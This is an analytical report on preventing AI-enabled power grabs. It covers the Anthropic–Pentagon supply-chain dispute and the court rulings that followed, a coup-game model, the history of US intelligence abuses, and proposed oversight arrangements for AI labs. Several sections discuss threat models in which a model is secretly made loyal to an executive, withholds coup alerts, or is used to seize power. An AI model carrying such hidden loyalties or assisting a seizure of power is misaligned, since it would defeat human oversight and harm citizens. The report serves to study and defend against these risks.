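An AI lab usually provides a way to analyse data rather than the data itself, but refusing to provide that analysis could matter just as much as withholding data. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing law. Government agencies can already buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, in some cases without a warrant, but they have lacked enough people to read it all. Spending ten minutes on the records of each of 340 million Americans would take about 57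 million hours, or a year's work for some 27,000 analysts. Thirty thousand AI agents, about as many as Anthropic had at work in August, could finish in 11 weeks if they ran around the clock at a human pace.

A use can be lawful and still give officials a kind of power that Congress never considered. Under a contract for "all lawful uses", officials themselves decide what is lawful until somebody brings a case, and people who don't know an agency is watching them can't sue.

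The June memorandum would leave companies much less able to refuse. It requires agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai took the Anthropic dispute as a sign that Washington won't accept suppliers' own "red lines" in security contracts.

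The government's reason for these terms is also relevant to power grabs by company insiders. Soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle, and a chief executive who could secretly update the military's AI could make it loyal to himself. The memorandum's rule would make both the shutdown and the secret update harder. But it treats secret changes and open refusals in much the same way, so it could also stop an honest executive from withdrawing a weapon that officials are misusing.

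### What the September ruling changed

Hegseth had based his designation on two laws, and Lin's ruling concerned only one. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether an open refusal could count as a supply-chain risk under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

That law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or control how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would also train Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the test depends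 "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

The conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains why the majority saw no conflict with Lin's ruling. The law in her case concerns what an "adversary" might do, which implies hostility, while the 2018 law covers "any person". Defence officials had also begun to doubt whether they could rely on Claude after Anthropic raised concerns about its use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had denied objecting to any particular military operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms rather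 than to its speech, as reflected in the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon found unreasonable would count as a risk. The technology industry group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, quotes the dissent at length in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and argues that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. Henderson's reading would still protect the government against a secretly loyal model while letting a company refuse openly.

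The ruling let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies could still buy it. Anthropic lost that defense business but kept the right to refuse, because the ruling didn't force it to supply anything. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court not to, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

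Competition may weaken this check more than any court does. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. In 2016 the FBI couldn't ask Samsung to unlock an Apple phone, but a military that can't use Claude can use another lab's model. One company's refusal can stop a surveillance programme only if its rivals also refuse or their models aren't good enough. A refusal may still warn the public, as Anthropic's did, and that matters somewhat under Rozenshtein's theory. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Rozenshtein was among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

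### One project instead of several labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the labs to merge into a government project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued against such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people. They worried mainly that a single project would concentrate power. If it had the only frontier models, no rival could match its leaders, test their claims or offer other people the same capability. Competing labs would have to sell their models to earn money, so more companies, agencies and citizens would have strong AI of their own.

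Hadshar and Davidson were less sure about the usual arguments for merging. A single project would end the race between American labs, which might let developers take more care, but China could respond by speeding up. The government could spend more on protecting one project, but foreign spies would also try harder to get in. They concluded that merging was probably a bad idea.

A critic could answer that having several labs also means having several groups of leaders who might try to seize power. The table uses invented numbers to compare one project with five, including an assumed 5 per cent chance that the leaders of any given project would try.

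| Arrangement | Chance that somebody tries | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a successful power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Five, with rivals that resist strongly | about 23% | 5% | about 1.2% |
| Five, with rivals that resist moderately | about 23% | 10% | about 2.5% |
| Five, with rivals that resist weakly | about 23% | 20% | about 4.9% |

With these numbers, five projects are safer only if rivalry cuts the chance of success from 50 per cent to less than about 10. The argument against centralisation therefore depends on rivals being able to notice a plot and act against it. Five labs that knew nothing about one another's internal models might be less safe than one that several institutions watched closely. However, all leaders are equally dangerous in this calculation, and the head of a government project might also command the army.

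The evidence from 2026 mostly points away from a merger. The June memorandum requires agencies to use "diverse suppliers", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the Pentagon had agreed in May to put eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks. The government's stated reason is that depending on one supplier leaves the armed forces exposed. Using several suppliers also limits the damage any one company's secretly loyal model could do.

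Other parts of the memorandum could make a later merger easier. They require agencies to plan high-security computing centres and set up shared exchanges for data and models. Both are reasonable for a large organisation to build, and nobody has announced that they are a step towards a single project. But buying from eight labs protects the government from a chief executive better than it protects citizens from the government, because power would still be concentrated if the same few officials ended up controlling all eight models.

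### What secrecy would hide

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public because the company was free to talk about it. Amodei published his refusal, reporters covered both sides, and the lawsuits made public private emails and an account of Hegseth's ultimatum. If the talks had concerned a classified programme, officials could have classified their own request. Company staff would then have risked prosecution for revealing it, and the public might never have known.

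Secrecy would therefore rule out some of the forms of resistance that Rozenshtein described. A company couldn't rally public opinion, though it might still challenge a demand before judges who can see classified evidence. Yahoo did this in 2007 and 2008, when it fought an order to hand over customers' communications without individual warrants. It lost after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public didn't learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company involved.

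Parts of the government's AI policy are already secret. The June memorandum provides for a classified annex within 90 days. An agency head who grants a company an exception must report it to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require a report to Congress. Kosiba didn't say which models the NSA used or whether any lab had given it an unreleased one. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of the models the NSA uses against Iran would help Iran defend itself, but secrecy would also protect an official who was using a model against domestic opponents.

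The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the rule. It also states, in wording common to presidential directives, that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. To sue, a citizen would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute, and would first need to find out what had happened. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text gives only "lip service" to civil liberties. That may be too harsh, since an honest official can cite a written prohibition when refusing an order. But the prohibition would do little to restrain officials whose superiors wanted them to break it and kept the results secret.

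### Why trust officials more than executives?

Defenders of a strong state role can point out that voters elected the president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold vital technology is dangerous even if it means no harm. Rozenshtein, who shared part of this concern, thought companies weaken self-government when they design products that stop officials from using lawful powers. A lab's restrictions might be wise this year, but its next chief executive could write self-serving ones, and voters would have no say.

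Officials also face more opponents than an executive does. Lin ruled against the president, and Henderson, whom a Republican president appointed, sided with Anthropic. In November 2026 voters gave the president's opponents control of Congress, and with it the power to issue subpoenas and control spending. Inspectors general, state governments and career staff can all hinder a dishonest official. A chief executive answers mainly to a board and shareholders, and may not really answer even to them if he controls most of the votes.

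These checks are real, but they can be slow. Lin temporarily blocked parts of the government's campaign within weeks, but her final ruling came six months after it began. The next presidential election is in November 2028, and a lab that is rapidly automating its research could change a great deal before then. Judges may also hesitate to intervene when officials cite a war. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Hegseth's designation while it considered the case, partly because it didn't want "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict.

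A second reply is that AI would add less to officials' power than to a company executive's, because the state already has an army. A president commands more than a million troops and large police and intelligence agencies, so on this argument he would hardly need a model like Claude to seize power. An executive would have to acquire force from almost nothing.

But soldiers can refuse to obey a president, and AI could remove that obstacle for someone who already controls the weapons and buildings and has the legal right to give orders. The state's existing force is therefore a reason to worry less about officials only as long as using it requires many people's consent.

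The replies support letting officials investigate and restrain a lab's leaders. They are a much weaker argument for letting the same officials use the lab's strongest models without independent supervision, because elections and courts work only if somebody outside the chain of command knows what is happening. They also depend on officials and executives opposing each other. But a chief executive who wants power and a president who wants to keep it could agree to use the lab's models and the army together. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon became public because neither side would give way. If they had secretly agreed, there would have been no ultimatum to report and no lawsuit in which a judge could examine their conduct.

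## What does the record of earlier guardians show?

An agency strong enough to protect a government may also be strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship problem, and they have studied it mainly in armies, which have often removed rulers instead of defending them. Any agency with enough power to stop the head of a frontier lab would pose the same problem.

American intelligence agencies have never seized power, but for decades they secretly spied on citizens and sometimes tried to ruin them. They did some of this at the White House's request and some without its knowledge.

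### When would a general rebel?

Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unlawful changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to earlier research cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). The usual explanation is that a serious threat forces a ruler to build a strong army, which is more likely to rebel. If so, coups should be more common when threats are serious.

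McMahon and Slantchev think this argument ignores what happens after a coup. The enemy is still there, and the general now has to fight it. For example, the soldiers who overthrew Mali's president in March 2012 still faced the Tuareg rebellion that had troubled him.

Their model has one ruler, one general and one enemy:

1. The ruler picks a general and gives him resources. The general's strength, s, is his competence multiplied by his resources.
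2. The general decides whether to attempt a coup. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). The attempt costs the general c, whether or not he wins.
3. An enemy of strength T then attacks. If the general is still in place, either as a loyal commander or as the new ruler, he defeats it with probability s/(s + T).
4. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving a ruler who survives is worth b (which is less than 1), and defeat is worth nothing.

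A loyal general's expected payoff is b × s/(s + T), where s is his strength and T is the enemy's. A rebel has to beat both the ruler and the enemy, so his expected payoff is s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c. The table uses the values McMahon and Slantchev chose for their graphs (b = 0.25, c = 0.30, and T = 1 and 4), with two illustrative values of s.

| General's strength | Enemy's strength | Chance of defeating the enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Choice |
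|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyal |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 0.08 | −0.08 | Loyal |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyal |

A strong general rebels only when the enemy is weak. When the enemy is dangerous, he stays loyal because he might soon lose the throne if he took it, while the losses he risks in a coup stay the same.

In the model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength therefore never suffers a coup. She gives the general a strength of 2 against the weak enemy and 4 against the strong one. To prevent a coup, though, she may have to keep the army weaker than she needs to fight the enemy.

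The ruler risks defeat or a coup when only the general knows how dangerous the enemy is. If she gives him an army of strength 2 and the enemy is strong, the army will probably lose. If she gives him one of strength 4 and the enemy is weak, he will rebel. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from uncertainty about threats, not from the threats themselves.

Some evidence supports this model. Other researchers have found that coups are less common during wars and international crises, when rulers and generals can both see the danger. But soldiers at the front also have fewer chances to plot, so the pattern doesn't prove that the model is right. It is also hard to measure how much rulers and generals disagree about a threat.

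The model also suggests that rulers have no reason to appoint incompetent generals, because they do better to appoint good ones and limit their resources. Saddam Hussein kept or promoted at least 19 of the 27 senior commanders who served under him at the end of the Iran–Iraq war, though one country is weak evidence. Similarly, a government worried about an overseer of AI labs could hire excellent technical staff and restrict what they may do.

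### What if the enemy is an AI company?

The point about information applies to an agency that watches labs. Its officials would know more than Congress about how dangerous the labs' models were, especially if the tests were classified, as the NSA's hacking benchmark is. If they exaggerated or overestimated the danger, legislators might give them more power than the real danger justified.

The reassuring part of the model applies less well to AI labs. A general who takes power can't add the enemy's army to his own, but officials who took over a lab would gain the AI that had made its executive dangerous. Suppose the strong general could seize the lab during a coup and so reduce the strength of the enemy he faces afterwards from 4 to 1. The value of a coup would rise from 0.10 to 0.34, while the value of loyalty would stay at 0.13. A more dangerous lab could therefore make the officials guarding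 against it less loyal. The original argument works better for a foreign threat such as China, which officials would still have to face after a coup.

Guardians can also betray a government by doing nothing. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army may decline to defend a dictator against an uprising, particularly if it expects to survive under the next regime. Officials watching a lab might similarly fail to report what they had seen if they thought the executive would win and let them keep their jobs.

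### Do rival forces prevent coups?

Rulers often set up presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the army's command so that no single force can overthrow them. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin used data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years to test whether it works. She explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that she drew on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed. This let her identify the forces that could realistically oppose the army.

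She also compared twelve failed and four successful coup attempts in detail. Earlier studies had often covered only rulers who counterbalanced and survived, which made it hard to tell whether the rival forces had saved them.

Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. De Bruin found that attempts were less likely to succeed when the ruler counterbalanced the military with other security forces. Military strength didn't seem to explain this, because it was only weakly related to counterbalancing and to whether coups succeeded.

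De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that rival forces work against coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. A presidential guard, for example, may resist because it expects the new rulers to disband it. Rival forces also make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since the commanders of different forces seldom meet.

Rival forces did not deter coup attempts, and attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin thinks this is because soldiers resent losing status and resources to a rival. But the data can't rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup.

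The kind of force also seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge reports that new militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant relationship with the number of attempts. An armed rival made a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, although few attempts did. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another attempt in 1965 led to civil war.

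De Bruin studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States, not presidents who try to stay in office unlawfully. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, published after the 2020 election, she said she had never expected anyone to think her book was relevant to America.

We can't infer from her results how much a second agency would reduce the risk of an AI power grab. Agencies that read a lab's records are not armed forces, and an executive who resents a new inspector has no troops to use against him. But the executive might still act sooner, before the inspector has learned how the company works, much as plotters may act before a new guard is ready.

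The mechanism is more useful than the numbers. Two overseers provide protection only if at least one expects to lose from a power grab and can resist it. If the same lab's AI did most of the work for both, they might look independent while depending on systems loyal to one executive. An automated force might also lack the concern for its own future that the people in De Bruin's rival forces had.

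### Thirty years of telegrams

The most detailed public record of misconduct by American intelligence agencies comes from the Senate's Church Committee of 1975 and 1976. Its *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes Project SHAMROCK, in which three telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams for almost thirty years.

During the Second World War, military censors could lawfully read this traffic. In August 1945, as that arrangement was about to end, two Army representatives went to New York and asked the companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages. An ITT official firmly refused. Western Union agreed, provided the attorney general didn't rule it illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it wouldn't want to be the only company not cooperating. ITT's president gave in, and RCA joined soon afterwards.

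The companies' lawyers had all advised against it. The executives feared prosecution and the communications workers' union, which often reported even minor breaches of the rules. They went ahead because the government gave them assurances. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he spoke for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that they wouldn't be prosecuted, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors.

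The following year, Forrestal's office tried to have Congress change the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, but not unanimously. Forrestal's representative preferred to let the bill drop rather than have senators debate it in public. A new defence secretary renewed the assurances in 1949, and there is no evidence that the companies ever asked for them again.

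The NSA never obtained a warrant for the telegrams its analysts read. By the early 1970s they were reviewing about 150,000 a month, but nobody knows how many they read in total. RCA and ITT handed over almost all their international messages, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign traffic.

At first, people sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand, so looking for particular Americans would have been very difficult. When RCA switched to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, NSA computers could search the messages automatically for names on a list. The companies apparently still believed, without having asked, that the agency took only foreign traffic, and the NSA didn't tell them otherwise. A lab that gave an agency access to a model for testing could end up in a similar position if new software let officials do much more with the same access.

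### Who knew about SHAMROCK?

The NSA's director, his deputy and one manager were responsible for SHAMROCK, and only two people held the manager's job between 1952 and 1975. Many other employees knew the programme existed, but the couriers who carried the tapes didn't know what analysts did with them. RCA and ITT staff in Washington thought they were helping the FBI. From 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, where the NSA could copy tapes.

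In 1968 a Western Union vice-president discovered an NSA microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. The courier said he worked for the Defense Department and didn't know what the arrangement was based on. Western Union kept giving the NSA messages sent to one country until 1972. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president since Truman had known about the program, which was called SHAMROCK.

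So the government could run a very large programme for decades without a large group of committed conspirators. Most of the people involved didn't know enough to object. In a lab, too, even before AI replaces the staff, an official or executive might only need to divide the work so that nobody doing it sees its purpose.

Congress learned of an NSA operation in New York partly by luck, when the Church Committee received papers from another inquiry in May 1975 that mentioned the CIA's cover for it. L. Britt Snider, the lawyer who investigated the NSA, recalls in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (1999) that he was 30 and had little experience of foreign intelligence. At first the NSA didn't confirm the operation, then it offered to tell only two senators. It gave the committee details in September, after newspapers had published parts of the story.

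Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said the program was no longer valuable and the risk of exposure had grown. The Church Committee (1975) heard that the companies had understood at the outset that the NSA would take only foreign targets' messages. Church read the committee's findings aloud at a public hearing that November, despite the executive branch's objections. Four months later, the NSA reported that a junior employee had been keeping a file on SHAMROCK. The agency had earlier assured the committee that it had searched its records, but it had missed this file.

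### From foreign messages to American protesters

The NSA also kept watch lists of Americans whose names other agencies supplied. The lists began in the early 1960s and grew in 1967, when officials wanted to know whether foreigners were influencing civil rights and anti-war protests. By 1969, under the codename MINARET, they could also cover people whose activities might cause civil disturbances. The programme's charter required staff to keep the NSA's name off the reports.

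The Church Committee concluded that at least two attorneys general and two defence secretaries knew in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, but none of them stopped it. The board that normally set intelligence priorities never formally approved the NSA's watch lists. Noel Gayler, the NSA's director, said he learned of the lists about a year after he took office, but a senior colleague testified that he had reviewed every report.

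Drug investigators used the same surveillance system. They decided they couldn't legally tap public telephones in New York, so they asked the NSA to monitor international lines that carried calls from cities across the country. They also gave the NSA the names of 450 Americans, which led to about 1,900 reports. This shows how quickly officials find new uses for a capability, although none of it was a power grab.

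### COINTELPRO

Besides watching people, the FBI tried to disrupt political organisations and discredit their members. It did this from 1956 to 1971 through a group of secret programmes called COINTELPRO. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, began with the Communist Party and later added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and the student left. Senate investigators counted more than 2,000 approved actions.

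FBI agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and spread rumours that activists were informers. In Chicago they sent a gang leader a fake warning that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would attack them first. In a related campaign, the FBI mailed Martin Luther King recordings of his private life and a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

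Hoover forbade agents to reveal the programmes outside the FBI. He told some attorneys general and White House officials about parts of the work against communists and the Klan, usually in general terms. Field offices proposed actions and headquarters approved them, so no judge or other outsider had to agree. Hoover had run the FBI since 1924 and held embarrassing information about many politicians, which made even presidents reluctant to challenge him.

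Anti-war activists were the first outsiders to uncover COINTELPRO. On the night of 8 March 1971, they broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its files and sent copies to newspapers. One document contained the word "COINTELPRO" without explaining it. Hoover ended the programmes in April 1971, but the public didn't learn what the word meant until Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for the records and received some in December 1973. The Church Committee then investigated in detail.

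### What changed in the 1970s

Congress created permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, and limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. Attorney General Edward Levi issued rules in 1976 that required evidence of likely violence and lawbreaking before agents could fully investigate a domestic group. The FBI's domestic security cases fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to several hundred by late 1976, though many were closed before Levi's rules took effect.

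According to the news programme Democracy Now!, the committee's work also led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. The act created a special court. Officials who bypassed it risked prosecution, and so did companies that helped them without proper authority.

The reforms limited the agencies but didn't end improper investigations. In the 1980s the FBI investigated a group that opposed American policy in El Salvador, collecting information on many people who had only taken part in lawful protests. FBI director William Sessions later disciplined six employees. Several later attorneys general loosened Levi's rules, which they could do without Congress because the rules were not a statute.

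The surveillance law faced a harder test after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That October, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some international calls and emails without the court's approval, along with bulk records of Americans' calls and internet messages. Senator Rockefeller later objected to this programme in the letter he kept in his safe.

As in 1945, the government needed help from communications companies and offered assurances to get it. It told them in letters that the president had authorised the collection and, in all but one letter, that the attorney general had found it lawful. AT&T and other companies cooperated. Qwest refused to supply its customers' call records without a court order. Companies may resist officials, as Apple did in 2016, but an agency can collect a great deal even if only some cooperate.

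Secrecy weakened the new checks too. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early legal opinions, and the White House wouldn't give the NSA's lawyers the full text. At first, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the programme.

The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after delaying the story for about a year at the government's request. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then came forward with documents about a secret room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. Customers sued the companies, but Congress gave them retroactive immunity in 2008, and the courts dismissed the claims.

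The NSA was collecting call records in bulk under secret court orders when Edward Snowden, one of its contractors, exposed the programme in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended it that year.

The reforms of the 1970s only partly worked. The public learned of the wiretapping after about four years and the bulk collection of records after almost twelve, compared with thirty for SHAMROCK. The 1978 law gave Qwest a reason to refuse to cooperate and customers grounds to sue. But leaks exposed more of what the agencies were doing than official oversight did, and Congress then protected the companies that had cooperated.

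### Why didn't these agencies seize power?

The NSA and FBI had secrets about thousands of people, and Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, but neither agency tried to overthrow the government. Presidents kept leaving office when their terms ended. Richard Nixon tried to use the agencies against his opponents, but he still resigned in 1974 when he lost his party's support. Anyone who thinks officials would inevitably use a lab's AI to take over the country has to explain why they didn't try it with earlier tools.

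One explanation is that some officials refused to cooperate. In 1970 a White House aide, Tom Charles Huston, proposed expanding the NSA's watch lists and using burglary against domestic opponents. Nixon approved the plan, but Hoover objected and Nixon withdrew it within days. In 1973 Lew Allen, the NSA's new director, stopped distributing reports from the watch lists and asked the other agencies to justify their requests. Attorney General Elliot Richardson then told him the lists were of "questionable legality".

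In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify that President Bush's surveillance programme was lawful. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask him instead, and he refused as well. Bush renewed the programme without the Justice Department's approval. He agreed to change it only when Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign.

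These refusals had real effects, but they were often late or incomplete. Hoover blocked Huston's plan while COINTELPRO was still running, and the NSA kept using its watch lists for another three years. The CIA gave up the Manhattan office in 1973 because its general counsel worried about operating inside the United States, but the NSA rented another one and continued SHAMROCK. Comey's protest changed Bush's programme without ending it, and the public didn't learn of the protest until 2007.

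The government also needed the cooperation of the officials who refused. Comey could withhold a signature, Allen could stop the reports, and a mass resignation might have forced Bush to explain himself in public. A president whose AI could do the lawyers' and analysts' work would still face courts and voters, but he would need to persuade fewer people.

Abusing surveillance is also easier than taking over a country. The NSA of the 1970s could read a protester's telegrams, but it couldn't command the army or run the civil service. Its restraint is therefore good evidence about how American officials use powerful spying tools, but much weaker evidence about how they would use AI that could replace soldiers and civil servants.

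## Which arrangements would guard against both company and state insiders?

Guarding against both company and state insiders would require several bodies that can see what a lab is doing but can't use its models. Those bodies would also have to survive an attempt by the chief executive or the president to get rid of them. This is hard in the United States because almost every official with the skills to inspect a lab works for the president. Most of the designs were still proposals in late 2026, and nobody had tried any of them against an AI power grab. The best way to judge them is to ask who could defeat each one.

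### Forethought's case for many overseers

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that labs disclose what their models can do and what they were trained to do, including models used only internally. Labs should also disclose who uses the models, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Ideally all of this would be public. Where publishing it would help terrorists or foreign rivals, the full details should go to many of the lab's own employees, officials in the executive branch, several legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The public would get a redacted version. Auditors would need enough access to check both the facts and the redactions, since a legislator can't tell whether a lab has left out something important.

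Labs would also set up their models to alert independent people if anyone asked for help with a coup. A secretly loyal model presumably wouldn't send the alert, so this would mainly catch plotters who hadn't tampered with the model.

More people should also share in decisions. Employees would keep some influence over a lab even after AI could replace them, and contracts would let the lab and the government each veto especially dangerous projects. Chips, computing power and models would come from separate companies where possible.

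The paper recommends different levels of access for different AI capabilities. Employees and auditors should have the AI that is best at AI research, because otherwise they couldn't detect a sophisticated secret loyalty. People who defend critical systems should get hacking tools first, with several parties watching how they use them. Strategic advice should usually be available to the public. If that is too dangerous, it should still go to board members, auditors, representatives of all parties and foreign governments. Few people should have access to weapons design capabilities, but several government bodies should oversee them.

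Every additional user is another person who could misuse or leak a dangerous capability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this but argue that the worst case is a single actor holding the capability. Withholding it from everybody isn't safe either if one person can get around the restriction, because that person would then be its only user.

They also accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Their main reply is that a leader can't remove some of them without another party's consent. For instance, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports this, because the department couldn't rewrite the company's terms but could punish it and buy from another supplier. Their second reply is that many would-be plotters are opportunists who wouldn't try if the means weren't readily available.

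Forethought would avoid merging the labs into one project unless that were necessary to reduce other risks. If a merger happened anyway, the paper sets these conditions:

- The government should work with private companies rather than nationalise them, and several organisations should sell access to the project's models.
- Legislative committees and courts should oversee the project, and ideally allied governments as well.
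- Written rules should forbid using the AI for a person's or party's political gain, require it to follow the law, and provide for sharing its capabilities.
- No official within the project should have too much power to decide alone.

But a merger would leave outsiders without comparable models, which would weaken the people who have to enforce these conditions. A court can order an audit, but it would still need an auditor who understood the technology.

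### Three overseers with one boss

Having many overseers helps much less if one person can control them all. Suppose three overseers watch a lab, and plotters have a 20 per cent chance of gaining control of each one by bribery, threats or getting a loyal replacement appointed. If the three are independent, the chance that the plotters gain control of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

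Now suppose the three share a superior, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this superior joins the plot and makes them all look away. Each overseer's total risk of failing is still 20 per cent, so when the superior is honest, each has about an 11 per cent chance of failing independently (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 = 0.20). The chance that all three fail is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³, or about 10.1 per cent. That is nearly 13 times the 0.8 per cent chance without a shared superior, even though each overseer is as reliable as before.

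| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that every overseer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent overseers | 0.8% |
| Three under one superior | 10.1% |
| Ten under one superior | 10.0% |
| Two under one superior and one independent | 2.2% |

Adding seven more overseers under the same superior barely reduces the risk, while replacing one of the original three with an outsider cuts it by more than three-quarters. The percentages are invented, but adding subordinates can never bring the risk below the chance that their common superior is corrupt.

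The four leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force all report to him and his chief of staff. Any of them might notice a company executive plotting to seize power. But if the plotter were the president or someone acting in his name, four agencies would protect little better than one.

The calculation also assumes that one honest overseer is enough, which is true if any overseer can raise the alarm alone. If all three had to agree first, plotters would need to corrupt only one of them to block it, and the chance that at least one of three independent overseers is corrupt is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). If any one of the three could take control of the lab alone, there would be the same chance that someone with that power was corrupt. So one overseer should be able to raise the alarm, but taking control should require several to agree.

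### What the president can take away

In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder to protect overseers from the president. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials like these "exercise the president's power, not their own", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

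The ruling overturns most of a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on to create independent agencies. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), only an exception for an agency that exercises no executive power survives. A regulator that could order a lab to stop work would almost certainly exercise executive power, so fixed terms would no longer protect its leaders from dismissal.

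Congress could send its own inspectors. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years, and the president can't dismiss him. But Congress can, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. So if a law granted access, the office's auditors could read a lab's records and report to Congress, but they couldn't shut anything down. American law makes it fairly easy to give inspection powers to officials outside the president's control, but very hard to give such officials the power to halt a lab's work.

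### Testing a model without using it

Overseers can test a model without becoming its users if the test conditions make its answers useless for anything else. The model would stay on computers that neither the agency nor the company's chief executive controlled alone. Testers would submit their questions in advance, and two separate bodies would log the answers. Hacking tests would use dummy networks, so any weakness the model found would exist nowhere else. Tests of political strategy could use an invented country.

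These limits would mainly restrain officials, since the chief executive would still have his model. They would also slow the search for a secret loyalty, which requires unplanned questions and close study of the model's inner workings. Investigators would therefore sometimes need freer access, with someone from another body present. An agency that wanted the same model for its ordinary work would have to buy it openly and use it under separate supervision.

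If the limits were only agency policy, the agency's head could quickly waive them. A statute would be harder to remove, and it could make unauthorised use a crime.

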